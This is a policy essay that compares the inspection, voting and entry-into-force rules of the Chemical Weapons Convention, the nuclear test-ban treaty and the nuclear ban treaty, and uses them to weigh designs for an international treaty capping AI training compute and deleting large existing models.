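The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. Under Article I, each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons. No party is exempt, so the states with the largest arsenals have the most to destroy.

*Article IV* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which runs the regime, sets out the duties of states that possess chemical weapons. A possessor must let inspectors see its stocks as soon as it has declared them. It must start destroying them within two years, finish within ten years of the convention's entry into force, and normally pay for the destruction and the inspections. For the most dangerous category, the Arms Control Association's *The Chemical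 Weapons Convention (CWC) at a Glance* lists interim destruction targets of 1 per cent after three years, 20 per cent after five and 45 per cent after seven. The rest was due by 29 April 2007.

The United States and Russia, which had the largest stocks, missed that date. They obtained the longest extension the convention allows, to April 2012, and missed that too. Koplow's *Train Wreck* calls the American delay a "blatant transgression" of one of the treaty's most fundamental provisions. In 2011 the other parties voted 101 to 1, with Iran against, to let the work continue under closer reporting. Russia finished in 2017. The United States destroyed its last munition on 7 July 2023, bringing the total destroyed to 72,304 tonnes (OPCW, 2023).

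The deadline was still useful because everyone could see who was late and by how much, unlike with the disarmament duty in Article VI of the NPT, which has no deadline.

The record covers only declared stocks, and investigators later found that Syria had used chemical weapons after joining in 2013. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the convention (Rozei 2023, *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*). The possessors also did not greatly value the weapons they gave up. The US Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, eight years before the convention opened for signature. The convention is therefore good evidence that equal duties can work, but weaker evidence that great powers will accept them for a technology they value highly.

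### Inspections that go ahead by default

Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another party's territory, and the other party has no right to refuse. *Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires that the accused state get at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive. The 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if it decides within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope.

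Stopping the inspection takes the votes of three-quarters of all Council members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. If both have seats on the Council, nine of the other 39 members can ensure the inspection proceeds by not voting against it. The accused state may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but it must then try to show in some other way that it is complying.

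Under the convention, Malawi could therefore send inspectors to an American laboratory, and the United States could not veto the visit. But no party appears to have used this right since 1997. A 1998 American law also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. The convention has no such exception, so a refusal would breach it, but Malawi could not force the United States to admit the inspectors.

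### The inequality that remained

The Chemical Weapons Convention does not give every party the same chance of a seat on its Executive Council. Under *Article VIII*, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, 16 of the 41 seats normally go to the states with the most significant chemical industries in their regions. Each member has one vote, and substantive decisions need two-thirds of all members, or 28 votes. The 16 could block a decision if they voted together, but they come from five regions and none has a veto.

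Developing countries have complained more about trade. *Article XI* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, bars parties from maintaining restrictions among themselves that impede peaceful chemical trade and are "incompatible with the obligations undertaken". The Australia Group, the supplier group for chemical and biological goods, still controls exports to other parties. Zanders wrote that its members' insistence on a separate regime had widened the rift between North and South.

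The group's members can reply that Article I also forbids them to help anyone make chemical weapons, so they have to check their buyers. This justifies refusing to sell to a suspicious company, but it would not justify refusing every buyer in a country that inspectors have found to be complying.

### The ban on nuclear explosions

The test-ban treaty also treats all parties equally on paper. Its text, reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), forbids every party to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". All parties have the same right to verification and the same duty to accept it, whatever their wealth or technical ability. A single vote against an amendment defeats it, so once the treaty is in force, Fiji could block a change as easily as France.

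Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, at least a third of each region's seats on the 51-member Executive Council would go to states chosen mainly for their nuclear capabilities, but one seat per region would rotate in alphabetical order. An inspection would need 30 votes in favour, a compromise between the two-thirds majority China wanted and the simple majority the United States wanted. The state requesting the inspection and the state to be inspected could speak but not vote, according to the treaty text published by the CTBTO, the organisation preparing to run the regime.

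The two treaties can give opposite results when members are divided:

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Council | 41 | 51 |
| If the Council does not act | The inspection goes ahead | No inspection takes place |
| Votes needed | 31 to stop it | 30 to approve it |
| Time to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| If 20 members favour an inspection and the rest oppose it | It goes ahead | It fails |

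Once the test-ban Council had approved an inspection, the inspectors would report within 25 days and could then continue unless a majority of all members voted to stop them.

None of this can happen until the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by 44 listed states that had nuclear reactors and took part in the negotiations. In November 2026 the Russian newspaper Kommersant counted 179 ratifications, including 35 of the 44. The nine missing states are in two groups:

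- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but not ratified.
- India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.

Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. The treaty's supporters expressed regret over the withdrawal at their 2025 conference, according to a declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Under the entry-into-force rule, North Korea's refusal alone keeps the treaty from taking effect, despite the ratifications of the 144 states not on the list.

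The monitoring network is working anyway. By the end of 2025, 293 of its 321 planned stations had met the technical requirements, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

### India's objection in 1996

India's prime minister called for an end to nuclear testing in 1954, but in August 1996 India blocked agreement on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty at the negotiations in Geneva. The treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3.

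India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, had explained in June that her country could not sign the text as it stood. It set no timetable for nuclear disarmament. It banned explosions but not laboratory work, which the nuclear powers could use to keep improving their weapons. India had carried out one test and the United States 1,030, so the ban would preserve the American lead in test data.

India was right about the data, but the nuclear powers would give something up too. The CTBTO says the treaty is meant to limit improvements to nuclear weapons and end the development of new types. Governments find it hard to trust a radically new design they have never tested. China had carried out only 45 tests, so it would give up more than the United States. India also wanted to keep the option to test, which it used in May 1998.

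India also objected to being named among the 44 states after it had said it would not sign the treaty. The list put no legal duty on India and let it keep the treaty from entering into force. But if the treaty was not in force after three years, states that had ratified it could meet to consider "measures consistent with international law" to speed up ratification. India had reason to expect pressure from such meetings.

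### The threat of new tests

Equality has since become an argument for testing again. In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume nuclear tests to be on equal terms with Russia and China, which he accused of testing in secret. Both denied it, and Kommersant pointed out that none of the five nuclear-weapon states had tested since the mid-1990s. The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, told the newspaper in November 2026 that a test by one major power could set off a "domino effect".

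Russia has promised not to be the first to test a nuclear weapon. Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare* reports that its envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, repeated in November that Russia would respond proportionately if the United States or anyone else tested one. The UN's disarmament chief had warned in August that even considering a test was dangerous (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

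An American underground test would not breach the test-ban treaty, which is not in force. But Article 18 of the Vienna Convention bars a state that has signed a treaty from defeating the treaty's object and purpose until the state has made clear that it will not become a party. The United States has said it will not seek ratification but has not withdrawn its signature, so lawyers could argue either way about whether that obligation still applies. A return to testing might reduce the American advantage, because China has far fewer test results and would probably learn more from each new test.

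### A ban without the nuclear powers

The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons follows the model of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It bans nuclear weapons for every party, and in 2022 its members agreed to give any nuclear-armed state that joined up to ten years to destroy its arsenal. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. All of them boycotted the treaty's first review conference, which ended in early December 2026, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

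The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) has 75 parties and wide support among other states. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* counts 33 of Asia's 45 states as parties, signatories or other supporters, although the region includes five nuclear-armed states. But the treaty cannot remove the nuclear powers' advantage, because they have not consented to be bound by it.

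### What a ceiling on AI training would freeze

Like the test ban, the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would leave existing advantages in place. As of September 2025, the largest training run in Epoch AI's published estimates had used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 500 times the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP.

Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead as one of the draft's drawbacks. The United States could no longer extend its lead, but it would keep much of what it had when the treaty took effect. A later treaty would probably preserve a larger gap, since developers have tended to train ever larger models.

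The gap would be smaller than 500 to 1 suggests, partly because anyone can download some of the models above the ceiling. Scher and colleagues estimate that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a Brazilian company used that model, the largest model in Epoch's estimates would have used only about 100 times as much training computation as that one.

Second, better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. If they cut it by two-thirds each year, then in less than six years a new model trained at the ceiling would match one trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But the MIRI draft also restricts research into better methods, because they would make the ceiling less safe, and this restriction would make the existing advantage last longer.

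### Deleting the large models

An AI treaty modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention would also require parties to give up the models they had already trained above the ceiling. Each party would declare these models, and the companies would retire and delete them under inspection. The treaty could require the largest to be deleted first, for example those above 10²⁶ FLOP within three years, those above 10²⁵ within seven and the rest within ten.

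Inspectors would have a harder job than they had with chemical weapons. Thousands of tonnes of nerve agent are difficult to hide, but a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fit on a portable drive. The MIRI draft lets anyone run 16 H100 chips unmonitored, and their combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory is enough to run such a model. Inspectors could check that large data centres had stopped using a model, but they could not prove that nobody had kept a copy. No government could recall a model that people around the world had already downloaded.

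Deletion would not make the parties equal either, because the companies would still have their data, chips and experienced researchers, and could rebuild faster than a newcomer if the treaty collapsed.

The main drawback would be lower participation. The United States and China would lose products that their companies sell and their own agencies use, and hospitals and firms elsewhere would lose access to them. If both governments refused to join, the treaty would resemble the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

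One way to put pressure on reluctant states is to let a treaty enter into force without them. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed only 65 ratifications, from any states. The US Senate approved it five days before it took effect, when staying out would have meant losing influence over the new organisation and exposing American chemical companies to trade restrictions. An AI treaty could do the same if its early members included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which supply equipment or memory that AI chipmakers need. It is doubtful that those governments would use that leverage against the United States, because they rely on it for their defence.

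### Stopping only new training

A test-ban-style treaty would be easier to check, because inspectors would look for large new training runs and could leave existing models alone. It would also require the United States and China to give up less. States that hoped to catch up would give up the most, and India could refuse for much the same reasons as in 1996.

| | Chemical-style treaty | Test-ban-style treaty |
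|---|---|---|
| New training above the ceiling | Banned for everyone | Banned for everyone |
| Existing models above the ceiling | Companies delete them | Companies keep using them |
| Hardest thing to verify | That nobody has kept a copy | That nobody is training in secret |
| States that give up most | The United States and China | States hoping to catch up |
| States most likely to refuse | The United States and China | India and other latecomers |

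Neither treaty should copy the test ban's rule that every state on a list must ratify before the treaty enters into force. If the drafters listed every state with a large stock of AI chips, any one of those states could delay the treaty for decades. They could instead require ratification by the United States, China and, say, 40 other states. The United States and China could each still block the treaty, but a ceiling would achieve little without them.

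For inspections, the chemical convention is the better model. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than ten hours, so a council that took 96 hours to decide would give the operator time to finish and erase the records. Even 12 hours' notice might be too long. Large declared sites would therefore need continuous monitoring, and suspected secret sites would need challenge inspections. Under the MIRI draft, the United States could block an inspection of an American site by withholding its vote on the council, whereas the chemical rule would bar it from taking part in that decision.

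If India refused to join, it would do less damage than if the United States or China did, because India would need foreign chips for large training runs and the parties could decline to sell them. A government that mainly wants to stop such runs soon should therefore prefer the test-ban design. India and other latecomers could ask for something in return, such as access to the existing large models on the same terms as American and Chinese users, and a deadline for companies to retire those models. They should ask before they ratify, because the United States and China would have little reason to agree once the treaty was in force.
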